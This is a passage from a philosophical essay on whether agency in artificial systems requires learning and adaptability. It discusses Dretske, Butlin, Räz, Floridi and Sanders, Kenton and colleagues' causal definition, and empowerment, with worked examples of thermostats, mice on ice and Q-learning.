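This objection damages Dretske's account because he defined action as behaviour governed by thought, so he cannot easily avoid saying what the thought is. It is less damaging to the claim that agency needs a history. Lockery and Stich themselves insist that a full account of the circuits would not explain why one rat presses in response to the light and its identical twin does not. To explain that, we need to know what happened to each rat. An account of agency that relies on learned control, and makes no claims about belief, can keep this point and drop the rest of Dretske's view.

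### The duplicate with no past

Suppose that an exact replica of a living adult assembles itself by chance in a swamp. Philosophers call him Swampman. He walks into town, orders a coffee and complains about the price. He has learned nothing, because he did not exist an hour ago, so if agency requires a history of learning, none of what he does is action. Many people take that as a good reason to reject the requirement.

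Butlin accepts the consequence that swampman would not immediately be an agent, and thinks it is correct. This is easier to accept because, on Butlin's view, a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does. If swampman enjoys his coffee and goes back to the same café the next day, his own experience already partly explains where he goes.

*Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, by Kasirzadeh and McGeer, also gives learning great importance but treats the duplicate more favorably. They distinguish dispositions, such as a vase's fragility, which a thing has because of what it is made of, from abilities, which an agent acquires through practice by trying something and adjusting to the result. They find something like these abilities in reinforcement learning systems, but none in rule-based programs such as the 1966 conversation program ELIZA. Yet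 they grant that a physical duplicate of a skilled creature would have all the same skills. Practice still matters because the abilities of living things decay without it. A dog whose owner stops rewarding it will eventually stop sitting on command, so a newly formed duplicate of a trained dog would be able to sit on command at first but would need practice to keep that ability.

That position is sensible for dogs, but it gives less support to a learning requirement for machines, because a network with frozen weights does not lose its skills through lack of practice.

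A more realistic duplicate than swampman shows what divides the two sides. Suppose a factory fault sets h to 0.3 in a new controller, which happens to go to a house whose boiler warms it by exactly 0.3 degrees in ten minutes. Next door, an older C learned the same value over the winter. On a cold morning, both start heating at ten past three. Someone predicting what the two devices will do can treat them as the same, but someone asking why each starts at that time will get different explanations. The older one starts then because it learned how fast its house warms, and the new one because of a factory fault. Dretske's theory is about this kind of explanation, but it doesn't follow that "agent" must be a word for explaining behavior rather than predicting it. The swampman case is so hard to settle because people use the word for both.

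### An image classifier that meets the conditions

Butlin's own objection is that Dretske's conditions are too weak. His counterexample is AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, the network receives an image and assigns a probability to each category. The training program then supplies the correct label and adjusts the weights to make that label more probable next time. After many images, some pattern of activity inside the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the output "panda". Training preserved the weights connecting the pattern to the output because of this correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three of Dretske's conditions, so its labels should count as actions on his account.

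Butlin thinks systems like AlexNet are plainly not agents. AlexNet performs a function, but so does a heart, which is not an agent either. AlexNet cannot do one thing for the sake of a later one, because its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. Even if it did, the training method could not detect the effect, because it compares each output only with the correct answer for that input.

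This problem had already come up with the sea slug. Lockery and Stich pointed out that Dretske's pattern fits the rat at its lever, but fits equally well conditioning in which the animal's behaviour has no effect on what happens to it. They thought this counted in Dretske's favour. On Butlin's view, it looks like the same gap that allows AlexNet to qualify.

Butlin's amendment, which he calls the instrumental view, adds a second condition to the demand for learning. An entity counts as an agent if and only if learning helps to explain why it gives certain outputs to certain inputs, and the process that shaped those responses is sensitive to instrumental value. To be sensitive in this way, the process must be influenced by information about how outputs change later inputs, and must work towards more of some particular feedback over a whole episode of interaction. Reinforcement learning usually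 fits this description, but supervised learning of the kind used to train AlexNet does not. Butlin means this as an account of minimal agency, the most basic distinction between agents and everything else, and leaves aside biological accounts that start from the norms of living things.

### How an early action gets credit for a late reward

The arithmetic of one common method, Q-learning, shows what this sensitivity consists of. Butlin describes it through a network that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. For each action a in each state s, the program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow. After acting, it sees the reward R and the new state s′, and computes an error:

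error = R + γ·Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here a′ is the action that looks best in the new state, and γ is the discount, which makes later rewards count for a little less. The program then moves its old estimate towards the new one, and the learning rate is the fraction of the gap it closes.

Take a path of two actions. The first leads from a starting room into a corridor and pays nothing. The second leads from the corridor to the exit and pays 10. Let the learning rate be 0.5 and the discount 0.9, with both estimates starting at 0. On the first pass the program computes:

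- first action: 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0
- second action: 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5

The first action has gained nothing, because when the program took it the corridor still looked worthless. On the second pass the corridor has an action worth 5:

- first action: 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25
- second action: 5 + 0.5 × (10 − 5) = 7.5

A third pass gives 4.5 and 8.75, and with more passes the estimates approach 9 and 10. The first action has never earned a reward itself, so its value comes entirely from the later reward it leads to.

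The example can be extended with a side door in the starting room that gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. After the program has tried each route once, its estimates are 1 for the door and 0 for the step into the corridor, so it prefers the door. After two tries of each, the estimates are 1.5 and 2.25. The program now prefers the step into the corridor, even though only the door gives an immediate reward, and any explanation of that preference has to include the exit.

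A trainer could teach a classifier to output "corridor" in that room by supplying the label. The resulting behaviour would be the same, but the classifier's training would contain nothing about the exit.

### Planners, bandits and mimics

Butlin runs the instrumental view over a series of other systems. Several of them behave sensibly and still fail.

A planner searches a complete model of its surroundings, supplied by a programmer, for the best course of action. A robot with a programmed route follows it through one particular maze. Both choose steps for the sake of later ones, but neither learned to do so, so neither is an agent. R-Max is an agent because it builds its own tables of what follows each action and the reward in each state, then uses them to look ahead. I think Controller C is also an agent, although it fits h and l by supervised learning. These two numbers describe how switching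 the boiler changes later readings, and C uses them to choose its starting time. What a system learns and how it uses it matter more than what the learning method is called.

In a bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines, a system tries different machines and learns from reward which one pays best. It may get very good at this, but its choices never affect its later inputs. Butlin says that systems built for such problems are generally not agents, because they have no such effects to exploit.

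The mimic is the hardest of these cases. Suppose a reinforcement learner has mastered a game, and engineers record what it does in every situation, then use supervised learning to train a second network on the record until it plays just as well. Butlin denies that the second network is an agent, because instrumental value played no part in its own learning, which consisted of matching answers to inputs. Instrumental value helps explain the network's moves only indirectly, since it shaped the player that produced the training data.

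Engineers often train a system by reinforcement learning and then freeze its policy. Butlin still counts such a system as an agent because its outputs result from the right sort of process. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders would not, because they require that an agent can still adapt. Butlin prefers his own view because he wants to start from actions and define agents as the things that perform them. He also draws on an analogy with biology, where most philosophers would say that a heart has the function of pumping because pumping is why hearts persisted. He argues that a history of reinforcement learning similarly gives a whole system a goal, by which we can judge its moves as better or worse, and that freezing the system does not erase this history.

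Together, the verdicts on mimics and frozen systems imply that two identical networks could differ in agency. If the mimic's training happened to end on exactly the same weights as the frozen player's, the player would be an agent and the mimic would not. This is the swampman problem in a form that an engineer could nearly build. A similar problem arises if somebody copies the player's weights to a second computer, which has no history of its own. Butlin says that his claims concern particular implementations and not algorithms, so he would have to decide whether the copy inherits the player's past. If it does, we need to know why copying the weights carries the history over when copying the behaviour does not. The same question arises for every buyer of a frozen C.

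An alternative is to require reasoning at the moment of action rather than a history of learning. Butlin objects that this would not separate AlexNet from the Atari player, since neither does much reasoning before it responds. This may persuade readers who are already sure that the Atari player is an agent. But a critic could argue that a network that turns pixels into joystick movements in a single pass is not much of an agent either, and that R-Max, which does look ahead, is a better place to draw the line.

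### Language models then and now

In 2022 Butlin judged that the large language models of the day, in their basic form, were not agents. They had been trained to predict the next word of existing text. The correct word was already given, like the label on a picture, and the model's guess did not change the text that followed. A model therefore could not have learned from this training to choose a word for its effect on later ones, even though in use each word it produces is added to its input.

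He saw how such a model might become part of an agent. A chatbot would act somewhat like R-Max if it could predict how a person will respond to a remark, evaluate the conversations that might result, and use both the predictions and the evaluations to choose its words.

He also mentioned InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 further trained by reinforcement learning on people's judgements of its answers, but did not judge it separately. It is a borderline case under his conditions. If the output is a whole answer, each prompt leads to one answer and one score, which is close to a bandit problem. If each word is an output, earlier words change later inputs, but only because the model's own words are fed back to it, and nothing outside the model responds until the answer is finished.

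Developers, including Mirtaheri and colleagues, have since trained language models by reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, which removes most of Butlin's original reason for saying no. To repair a program, for example, a model opens a file, reads it, changes a line, runs the tests and reads the failures. What it reads at each step depends on what it did before, and the reward may come only when the tests pass. Like the step into the corridor, opening the right file earns no reward in itself. The training method may strengthen every step of a successful attempt without estimating the value of each. That should not matter, since Butlin accepts Monte Carlo control, which averages the total reward that followed each action and never represents where the action led.

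So a language model with this training seems to meet the instrumental view's conditions for agency, at least for some of what it does. Much of its behaviour still comes from its earlier training to predict text, which may fully explain why it completes a proverb. But it may run the tests before editing anything because doing so had been rewarded. Butlin allows that not every output of an agent is an action, so the same model can produce both actions and outputs that are not actions.

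Developers often train a smaller model by supervised learning on the recorded work of a larger one. If the larger model learned from reward and the smaller one only from the records, his verdict on mimics has the awkward consequence that only the larger one is an agent, even if both repair the same program by the same steps. A user could not tell which one they had without asking how developers trained it.

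### Owning the mechanism

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, also argues that agency requires learning, but his account demands less than Dretske's because it doesn't require beliefs or reasons. On his account, an agent must have control over what it does, and it has control if the mechanism behind its behaviour is its own. The mechanism becomes the agent's own by being acquired through learning.

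His test case is Projective Simulation, a reinforcement learning model made of nodes joined by weighted links. An input activates one node, and the model moves from node to node at random, with stronger links more likely, until it reaches an output. In the simplest version, the model defends a line of doors against an attacker, who shows a left or right arrow before each move. The defender has to move the same way as the attacker, but at the start it has no information about what the arrows mean. Each arrow has one link to "left" and one to "right", both with weight 1, so each move has a probability of one half. A successful move adds 1 to the weight of its link. After one success the probability of that move is 2/3, and after eight it is 9/10.

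Räz argues that nothing the model does in the first round is its own, because the designers chose the links and the weights, and the rest is random. Later, the weights reflect what happened between the model and the attacker rather than the designers' choices or chance, so the moves that follow from them are, in a very rudimentary way, actions.

He compares this with models that he does not count. One has the correct links from the start and never fails, but all the credit goes to its designers. Another always moves at random. After 250 rounds, the attacker reverses the meaning of the arrows. The model that started with the correct links then fails every time. A typical learner drops from over 90% success to under 10% and then recovers, helped by a setting that makes old weights fade.

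A fourth model is a harder case for Räz's account. It repeats whatever move last worked for an arrow and switches after a failure. It recovers from the reversal after one mistake per arrow, which is faster than the learner. Räz still denies it agency, because its designers specified how it reacts in every situation and its behaviour merely depends on its history. He requires that the mechanism itself can change. But the designers of Projective Simulation also fixed how every reward alters the weights, as Turing's point about complete rules would lead us to expect, and the switching model's current link from arrow to move does change with experience. The real difference between the two is how much of the solution the designers worked out beforehand. The switching model's designers foresaw a reversal and built the model to handle it. This difference is a matter of degree, and Räz himself speaks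 of designers handing over control gradually. By this measure, B's designers handed over nothing, C's handed over its two estimates, and D's handed over rather more, because D can replace the variables in its model.

Räz and Butlin also differ over the game with the arrows. The defender's move doesn't affect which arrow comes next, so by the reasoning that excludes bandits, the defender is not an agent however well it learns. They would agree about a second test, a maze in which the model gets a reward only at the goal. For this test, Räz describes an addition called glow. Each link the model uses starts to glow, and the glow fades with every step. When the reward arrives, the links share it in proportion to their remaining glow, so early turns get some credit for leading to the goal. The model needs several hundred steps to find the goal at first and about 15 after training, while the shortest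 path takes 14.

In some of Räz's results, agency depends on the surroundings as well as the system. In one game, every arrow comes in a colour that is new to the model. A model that treats each coloured arrow as new never does better than chance, while one that can group arrows by direction learns the game. He concludes that the first model is not an agent in this game, though it could be one in a world where colours repeat. Agency can also depend on speed. If a model responds so slowly that the arrows change meaning before it moves, it never learns and so never acts.

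In one sense, then, agency grows on this account, because the model comes to own more of the mechanism behind its moves. But the defender can still only move left or right, as it could before it learned anything.

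## Whether agency requires still being able to adapt

Butlin would still count Controller C as an agent after a manufacturer locked its two estimates, because his account depends on how the controller's responses came about. Other philosophers and computer scientists look at what a system can still do, and on their accounts the locked controller lacks something agency requires.

### Three criteria and a choice of what to observe

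Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set out to define agents without mentioning free will or mental states. They wanted people to be able to discuss the good and harm that software does without first settling whether it has a mind. They describe a system by its states and by its transition rules, which determine how it passes from one state to another, and they give three criteria for agency:

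1. Interactivity: the system responds to a stimulus by changing state.
2. Autonomy: the system can change state without a stimulus.
3. Adaptability: the system can change the transition rules by which its state changes.

Controller A, the plain thermostat, meets only the criterion of interactivity. It switches the boiler when the temperature crosses 19°C, does nothing between crossings, and always follows the same rule.

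Whether a system meets the criteria depends on the level of abstraction, Floridi and Sanders's term for the set of features an observer chooses to record. Someone buying a used car may record its previous owners and its locks, while a mechanic records the condition of the engine. Both describe the car correctly, but some questions about it can be answered from only one of the descriptions.

They illustrate this with Menace, a machine for learning noughts and crosses that Donald Michie built from matchboxes in the early 1960s. Menace has about 300 boxes, one for each position it can face, and each box contains coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. The operator finds the box for the current position, picks a bead at random and makes that move. After a loss, the operator throws away the beads picked during the game. After a draw, the operator puts each bead back with one more of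 its colour, and after a win with three more. Suppose a box holds one bead for each of four moves, and the operator picks the red one. The chance of picking red from that box next time is zero after a loss, two in five after a draw and four in seven after a win.

An observer who records only the board during a single game can see that Menace responds to its opponent, but cannot see it learn. An observer who follows a long tournament sees the results improve, and can tell that Menace's way of choosing moves is changing. At this level Menace meets all three criteria and counts as an agent. An observer who can also open the boxes and read the operator's instructions finds a fixed procedure applied to changing numbers of beads. At that level Menace is not adaptable, so it is not an agent.

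Turing had already distinguished a machine's current rule, which changes, from its complete rule, which does not. For Floridi and Sanders, whether the machine is an agent depends on which of these rules an observer can see. A company could then end its program's agency by publishing the source code, at least for anyone who reads code. Floridi comes close to accepting this when he argues that most users of commercial software have no access to its code, so the right level of abstraction for describing it is the one that hides the code.

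A system that has learned very little can also look adaptable if some of its stored state is hidden. An observer who records each night's temperature and the next day's starting time, but not Controller B's stored readings, will see B start an hour early one week and two hours early another, after equally cold nights. B's rule will seem to have changed, just as Menace's does to someone who cannot see the beads. If an apparent change of rule is enough for adaptability, the criterion does not separate learners from ordinary formulas.

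Floridi replies that levels of abstraction can be compared, and some serve a given purpose better than others. Someone choosing a heating controller has good reason to record what happens when the boiler changes. At a level that includes this, C adjusts and B does not, whatever else the observer can see. Insisting on the most detailed level would also rule out people as agents, since their brains presumably follow fixed laws too.

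*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* gives the designer's view more weight. It describes an artificial agent as controlled by a table that may be unmodifiable, partly modifiable or fully modifiable. It argues that, at the designer's level, an agent with an unmodifiable table differs from a human being and is not a moral agent. This correction is useful because a designer who knows everything about C can still identify which parts of it change with experience. The locked C has no such parts, even if its buyer cannot see that.

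### A mouse on ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes identifying agents by experiment rather than by a list of properties. The experimenter changes what a system's actions do and checks whether the system begins to act differently. The test is based on the idea that agents act for reasons. A firm sets a price because it expects a profit, and would choose another if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

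Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor. With probability 0.75 it goes the way it chose, and with probability 0.25 it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that chooses right can succeed by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

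0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

Choosing left succeeds only 30% of the time. Now suppose that the experimenters put the cheese on the right with probability 0.1 instead. Choosing right then gives

0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30

When the cheese moves, a mouse with a fixed habit of going right drops from 70% success to 30%, while a mouse that learns to choose left gets back to 70%. Nobody could have told the two mice apart by watching them before the move, which is why the definition concerns what a system would do as well as what it does.

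The mouse should also adapt to changes in the ice. If it slips 75% of the time and the cheese is mostly on the right, it should aim left. If the experimenters change both the ice and the cheese, it should go back to aiming right, since 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 is again 0.70. So a mouse that merely did something different whenever its surroundings changed would fail, because it has to respond to what its choice now leads to.

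To generalize this, Kenton and colleagues attach a second variable, called a mechanism, to each ordinary one. The slip probability is the mechanism for the mouse's position, the cheese probability is the mechanism for its reward, and its decision rule is the mechanism for its choice. Experimenters vary one mechanism while holding the rest fixed, and record whether the decision rule changes. They can also test whether it changes for the sake of getting the cheese. If the reward no longer depends on the mouse's position, the mouse should stop adjusting to the ice, because its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. If its choice no longer affects its position, it should stop adjusting to the location of the cheese. If it kept adjusting in either case, it would be doing so for some reason other than getting the cheese.

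Each change must last for many trials so that the mouse can learn about it. If the cheese moves for only one trial without warning, even an excellent learner will still go right. Kenton and colleagues measure the decision rule after learning has settled, which strictly speaking would take infinitely many trials. The definition therefore ignores how fast a system learns. A controller that needed ten winters to adjust to a new boiler would count as an agent, just like one that needed a week.

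Kenton and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that their procedure correctly identifies the agents in a system and their decisions and goals. Every agent must make the best available choice after any change, and must not switch between equally good options without a reason. Real mice do not always make the best choice. The experimenters must also be able to set every mechanism as they like. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds the real decisions but may also report false ones.

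When the owner fits a weaker boiler, C passes the test and B fails it, because B's twenty minutes per degree stay the same. In other cases, Kenton and colleagues' definition counts more systems as agents than Butlin's does. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor takes the action that the critic rates highest. Kenton and colleagues count both as agents. The critic qualifies because its goal is to predict the rewards accurately and its predictions would change if the rewards did. By the same reasoning, the training process of an image classifier seems to be an agent whose goal is to match the labels. Butlin excludes classifiers because their outputs don't affect their later inputs, but Kenton's group requires only one choice per trial, which is all the mouse makes.

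### When the policy is frozen

Suppose somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent by the causal definition. If the designers had known about the rewiring, however, they would have built the thermostat differently, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process is an agent, though the frozen policy it produces generally is not.

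Butlin reaches the opposite conclusion from Kenton and colleagues about the frozen policy, though both trace the policy's fit with its task to training. Kenton and colleagues write that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. They and Butlin disagree about whether the frozen policy inherits that goal-directedness.

The causal definition works better for duplicates than Butlin's does. A mimic with the same weights as the game player it copied will respond identically to any change, so either both are agents or neither is. Swampman is an agent as soon as he exists, provided he would try another café if the first one were closed.

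The causal definition, however, makes it hard to say what is acting after training has ended. Suppose a company trains a network to play a game, deletes the training program and sells copies of the network. The copies keep winning games, but the process that counted as an agent no longer exists, so it would be strange to call the wins its actions. A defender of the definition could compare the copies to the rock, which also does well as long as the pipe stays the same size. But the rock fits the pipe by accident, whereas the network plays well because training selected moves that led to wins, so the comparison is not quite fair. Butlin's account does more to explain this difference.

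Anyone predicting a system's influence still has a practical reason to include the training process. Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed a recommender that would aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, and they expected it to have no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, point out that developers usually build such a model from past clicks. Some of those clicks come from people whose opinions earlier recommendations had already shifted. If people started to react differently to recommendations, the model would change, and so would the policy trained on it. So even if the recommender is frozen while people use it, the larger system that includes training adapts to its own effect on people.

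### Adapting without changing the weights

The conclusion about frozen policies holds "in general", but a frozen network can respond to new consequences if its context contains a record of them.

Suppose developers train a network on many mouse boxes. In half of them the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and in the other half with probability 0.1. They then freeze the weights. In a new box, the network has a 50% chance of success on the first try. Say that it goes right and gets the cheese, which is all it can observe. There is now a 70% chance that this is a box with the cheese mostly on the right, so going right again will succeed with probability

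0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

If the first try had failed, going left next would also have succeeded with probability 0.58. As the record grows, a well-trained network approaches a 70% success rate in both kinds of box without any change to its weights.

Whether such a network changes its policy depends on what counts as one trial. In the mouse example, a policy is a rule for one trial, and the mouse revises it between trials. On that reading, the network's policy changes from going right to going left as the record fills up, and the network is an agent. But someone could also treat the whole series of tries as a single long trial. The network then follows one fixed rule that covers every possible record, and its policy never changes.

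The first reading is better because the second would also exclude the mouse, and Kenton and colleagues clearly want both mice and people to count as agents. If the mouse's brain follows the same learning procedure all its life, then over a long enough trial the mouse also has only one rule. They say humans are easy to test because one can tell them how the consequences of their actions have changed. One can do the same with a language model, whose weights are frozen while it reads the message.

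Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, adopt interactivity, autonomy and adaptability as criteria for basic agency, and judge that current systems fall short. They describe language models as static, reactive and unable to learn from experience in real time, and contrast them with a bacterium that continually adjusts its course to survive. This accurately describes the weights, but not how the models behave in use. Mirtaheri and colleagues' model, for instance, did much better once it could consult records of its own earlier attempts. Formosa and colleagues also object that developers choose a system's objectives in advance, which applies whether or not the system adapts.

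A change in context usually disappears at the end of a session, but a system may not need lasting learning to be an agent. Suppose that a woman can no longer form lasting memories. She finds the kitchen door locked and goes round through the garden. Tomorrow she will try the door first again, because she won't remember that it was locked. Yet she goes through the garden in order to reach the kitchen, which suggests that she is acting as an agent even though she won't retain what she learned.

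A frozen network can adapt only to some changes, depending on its training. If the cheese never moved partway through a box during training, the network may give old tries as much weight as recent ones, and so recover slowly when the experimenters do move the cheese. After a hundred successful tries going right, it may need about another hundred before the record favours the left. A network can therefore meet the causal definition for one kind of change and fail it for another.

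### What a system that adapts must contain

A system may need very little information to adapt to a few changes. Several mathematical results concern systems that adapt to many changes. These results build on Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's theorem (1970) that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), by Richens and Everitt, considers an agent that performs well under a large set of changes to its environment, as measured by regret, the gap between the agent's result and the best possible one. Researchers already knew that an accurate causal model makes it possible to find low-regret policies after such a change. Richens and Everitt prove the converse, that an approximate causal model of the environment can be derived from the policies of an agent whose regret stays below some limit across enough changes. If the policies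 are optimal, the model is exact.

Suppose, in a variation on the mouse example, that the cheese is always on the right, but the mouse can also stay in the middle, where it finds an equally good piece with a probability that the experimenters choose. The mouse sometimes slips on the ice, so going right succeeds with probability 0.75. An optimal mouse goes right when the chance of finding cheese in the middle is below 0.75 and stays put when it is above. By raising that chance step by step, the experimenters can infer the slip probability from the point where the mouse switches, without examining the ice. If the mouse's regret can be as large as 0.05, the switch may come anywhere between 0.70 and 0.80, so they learn the slip probability only approximately.

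*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a related theorem that Richens and colleagues published in 2025, in which the environment stays the same and the goals vary. An agent with limited regret across a rich enough family of multi-step goals must have learned an approximate model of how its actions change the environment.

These theorems connect broad competence with an information model. They do not show that a good agent must be able to revise that model, or that it must have learned it in the ordinary sense, let alone while in use. In both theorems, the agent is a mapping from a stated task or environment to a policy. It is told which task or environment it faces, and one recovers the model by checking what policy it gives for each. Makers who understood the ice could write out the best policy for every change in advance, and this table would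 satisfy the conditions. It would contain a model of the ice because its makers had put one there.

Yamin and colleagues remove the label that identifies the agent's environment, so the agent has to work out which environment it is in from its own observations and actions. They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same situation, a policy that does well in both must reach that situation with different memory contents in each.

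Suppose the mouse first walks down a passage where a mark on the wall shows which side has the cheese, and then comes to a fork that looks the same in every box. A wrong turn costs 0.4, the difference between 70% and 30%. Yamin and colleagues measure how far the memory contents differ on a scale from 0, when they follow the same pattern in both kinds of box, to 1, when they never coincide. If the mouse always reaches the fork and later rewards count in full, the difference is at least

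1 − s₁/0.4 − s₂/0.4

where s₁ and s₂ are limits on how far the policy falls short of the best possible result in each kind of box. With a shortfall of at most 0.04 in each, the difference is at least 0.8. With 0.2 in each, the bound falls to zero and the theorem no longer requires any memory.

This fits the frozen network in the unmarked boxes. On its first try, nothing in its record distinguishes the boxes, so no policy could do well in both. The network can do well later only if its context preserves what happened. The theorem makes no assumption about how the memory works, so storing it in the context would presumably work as well as changing the weights.

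However, a memory that separates the boxes need not contain a model of them. At the fork, the mouse needs to remember only "left" or "right", which isn't enough to tell whether the cheese is there 90% of the time or 80%. Yamin and colleagues prove that one can decode the local effects of actions from memory only if the memory is good enough to estimate the value of each action for a range of additional goals that test what will happen next. C stores a number for the strength of the boiler, so it could calculate how long to heat the house for any target temperature, which a device that stored only "start at five" could not do.

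### Choosing where the system ends

In Kenton and colleagues' analysis, a thermostat is an agent only when considered together with its designers, so the judgement depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every judgement about agency depends on such choices, which together they call a reference frame.

One account of agency, drawn largely from the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, sets four conditions. An agent must be distinct from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have goals, and adapt its behaviour to them. The observer has to make a choice when applying each one. For example, an observer may or may not count the stick a person uses to feel their way as part of that person. An observer can also draw the boundary of a learning network around all its layers or only the last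 few, and the best policy may differ between the two. Kenton and colleagues accept that the agents their procedure finds depend on which variables the experimenters include. They describe the actor and critic as two agents in one diagram and as a single agent in a coarser one, and consider both diagrams accurate.

Almost anything can be said to have a goal if nothing restricts which goals count. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C behaves exactly as if it wanted the room at 20°C. A rock rolling downhill can be described as having the goal of reaching the bottom. The same problem arises mathematically, because a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour.

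Abel and colleagues draw on the earlier result about continual learning to discuss adaptation. A fixed policy is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if adaptation requires responding differently to the same input later.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but that does not make the whole question of agency arbitrary. A train passenger is at rest relative to the carriage and moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track, yet speed is not a matter of taste. Similarly, two observers who agree on the variables in the mouse's box will both find that the fixed mouse drops to 30% and that the other one recovers. The comparison has limits, because physics has exact rules for converting between frames and no one has supplied such rules for agency. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical, and leave a formal definition of frames,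 a proof and a principle for choosing between frames to later work.

One such principle, which they trace to Dennett, is to prefer the description that is most useful for explaining and predicting behaviour. This eliminates many of the strange cases. If the broken thermostat really had the goal of keeping the room at 20°C, it would compensate when somebody opened a window or reversed the controls. It doesn't, so describing it as having that goal explains no more than saying that its dial is stuck. A goal of zero reward predicts nothing. Interventions like those on the mouse's box can therefore rule out many goals that are consistent with a system's past behaviour, although someone still has to choose which interventions to try.

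Frame-dependence is a bigger problem for careless comparisons between learners and static software. Someone who describes a learner by its current rule, which changes, and an ordinary program by its complete rule, which doesn't, will always find a difference in kind. But that difference comes from using two frames, and a fair comparison uses the same frame for both. The frame that separates C from B can be applied to both kinds of system, because it counts only changes in how a system's information relates its actions to their results. It is also useful because it lets us predict which house will be warm at breakfast after the owner changes the boiler.

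### The octopus's tentacle

Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, argues that Floridi and Sanders's three criteria for agency (interactivity, autonomy and adaptability) admit things that are not agents. About three-fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its tentacles. A tentacle can tell food from other objects by touch and chemical sense, and it keeps its reflexes for up to three hours after being cut off. When an octopus brings an object to its mouth, the tentacle's own nerves determine where it bends, without instructions from the brain. The tentacle also seems to store patterns of movement built up through repeated contact with the environment. Figà-Talamanca concludes that it meets all three criteria.

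Yet he denies that it is an agent. If a severed octopus tentacle picked up a piece of food and bent exactly as before, nobody could say whether it was fetching the food, inspecting it or merely twitching, because there would be no mouth for the food to reach. In an intact octopus, the movement counts as fetching only because of what it does for the whole animal. Similarly, he argues, the software in a self-driving car computes and adjusts routes, but this counts as driving only because a passenger has decided to go somewhere. He says that both the severed tentacle and the software lack "functional unity".

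Floridi and Sanders could question whether the tentacle is adaptable. It bends at a different point for a nearer object, but a fixed rule could produce that response to a new input. The stored patterns are better evidence, but Figà-Talamanca says that they were probably acquired through experience and that the central brain stores what the octopus has learned about particular objects. A severed tentacle that learned a new movement would be a stronger counterexample.

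The argument also moves from how observers recognize an action to what makes something an agent. Figà-Talamanca says the difficulty lies in interpreting the tentacle, not in its internal properties. But a tentacle's movement might be hard to interpret because observers lack information. The causal definition suggests a way to look for the boundary without relying on interpretation. Suppose experimenters changed the setup so the usual bend no longer brought food to the mouth. If the movement changed only when the tentacle was connected to the brain, that would be evidence that the octopus is the agent. If a tentacle corrected the movement by itself, it would have some claim to be an agent too.

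Figà-Talamanca considers the objection that people also depend on a larger whole, since a sailor's work makes full sense only as part of sailing the ship. He answers that we can describe a sailor's actions in terms of intentions even when we watch that sailor alone, whereas a compass has a purpose only for the person using it. He allows rare exceptions, such as performers in an artwork whose movements would look meaningless to anyone who did not know about the piece.

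This reply is convincing when applied to the compass, and perhaps to route-planning software, but less so when applied to newer systems. An engineer who read a record of a language model's edits and test runs could tell that the model was repairing a program without knowing who asked for the repair or why. The model therefore seems closer to the sailor than to the compass.

Figà-Talamanca has a stronger requirement, however. He explains functional unity as a system's ability both to generate its own goals and to pursue them, and he thinks neither the tentacle nor the octopus's brain has this ability by itself. The model fails this requirement if its goal came entirely from the person who asked for the repair, no matter how well it adapts.

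## Measuring how far a system's agency extends

We can use an account of what agency requires to decide whether a learning system is an agent, but this need not show whether its agency grows. To test for growth, we need a quantity that could increase as the system learns. People who talk about growing agency may mean any of three quantities.

Reach is the range of outcomes a system could bring about. Controller C, the heating controller that learns how its house warms, would gain reach if it were connected to the window blinds. Skill is how well a system uses the reach it already has, and C gains skill by learning when to start heating. The scale of a system's goals is how far they extend in space and time. A controller that had aimed only to have the house warm at breakfast would gain scale if it began aiming to keep the whole street's fuel bill low over the winter. A system can have a lot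 of one and little of another, as with a prisoner making plans for her grandchildren, who has large-scale goals but hardly any reach.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), proposed a measure of reach meant to work for any animal or robot. They noticed that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as rank does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. They based the measure on information theory instead of a count of available actions, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions.

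Mutual information measures how much, on average, knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a friend tosses a fair coin out of sight and reports the result honestly, the report carries one bit about the coin, but it would carry none if the friend said "heads" every time.

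Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between a system's actions and what it senses afterwards:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

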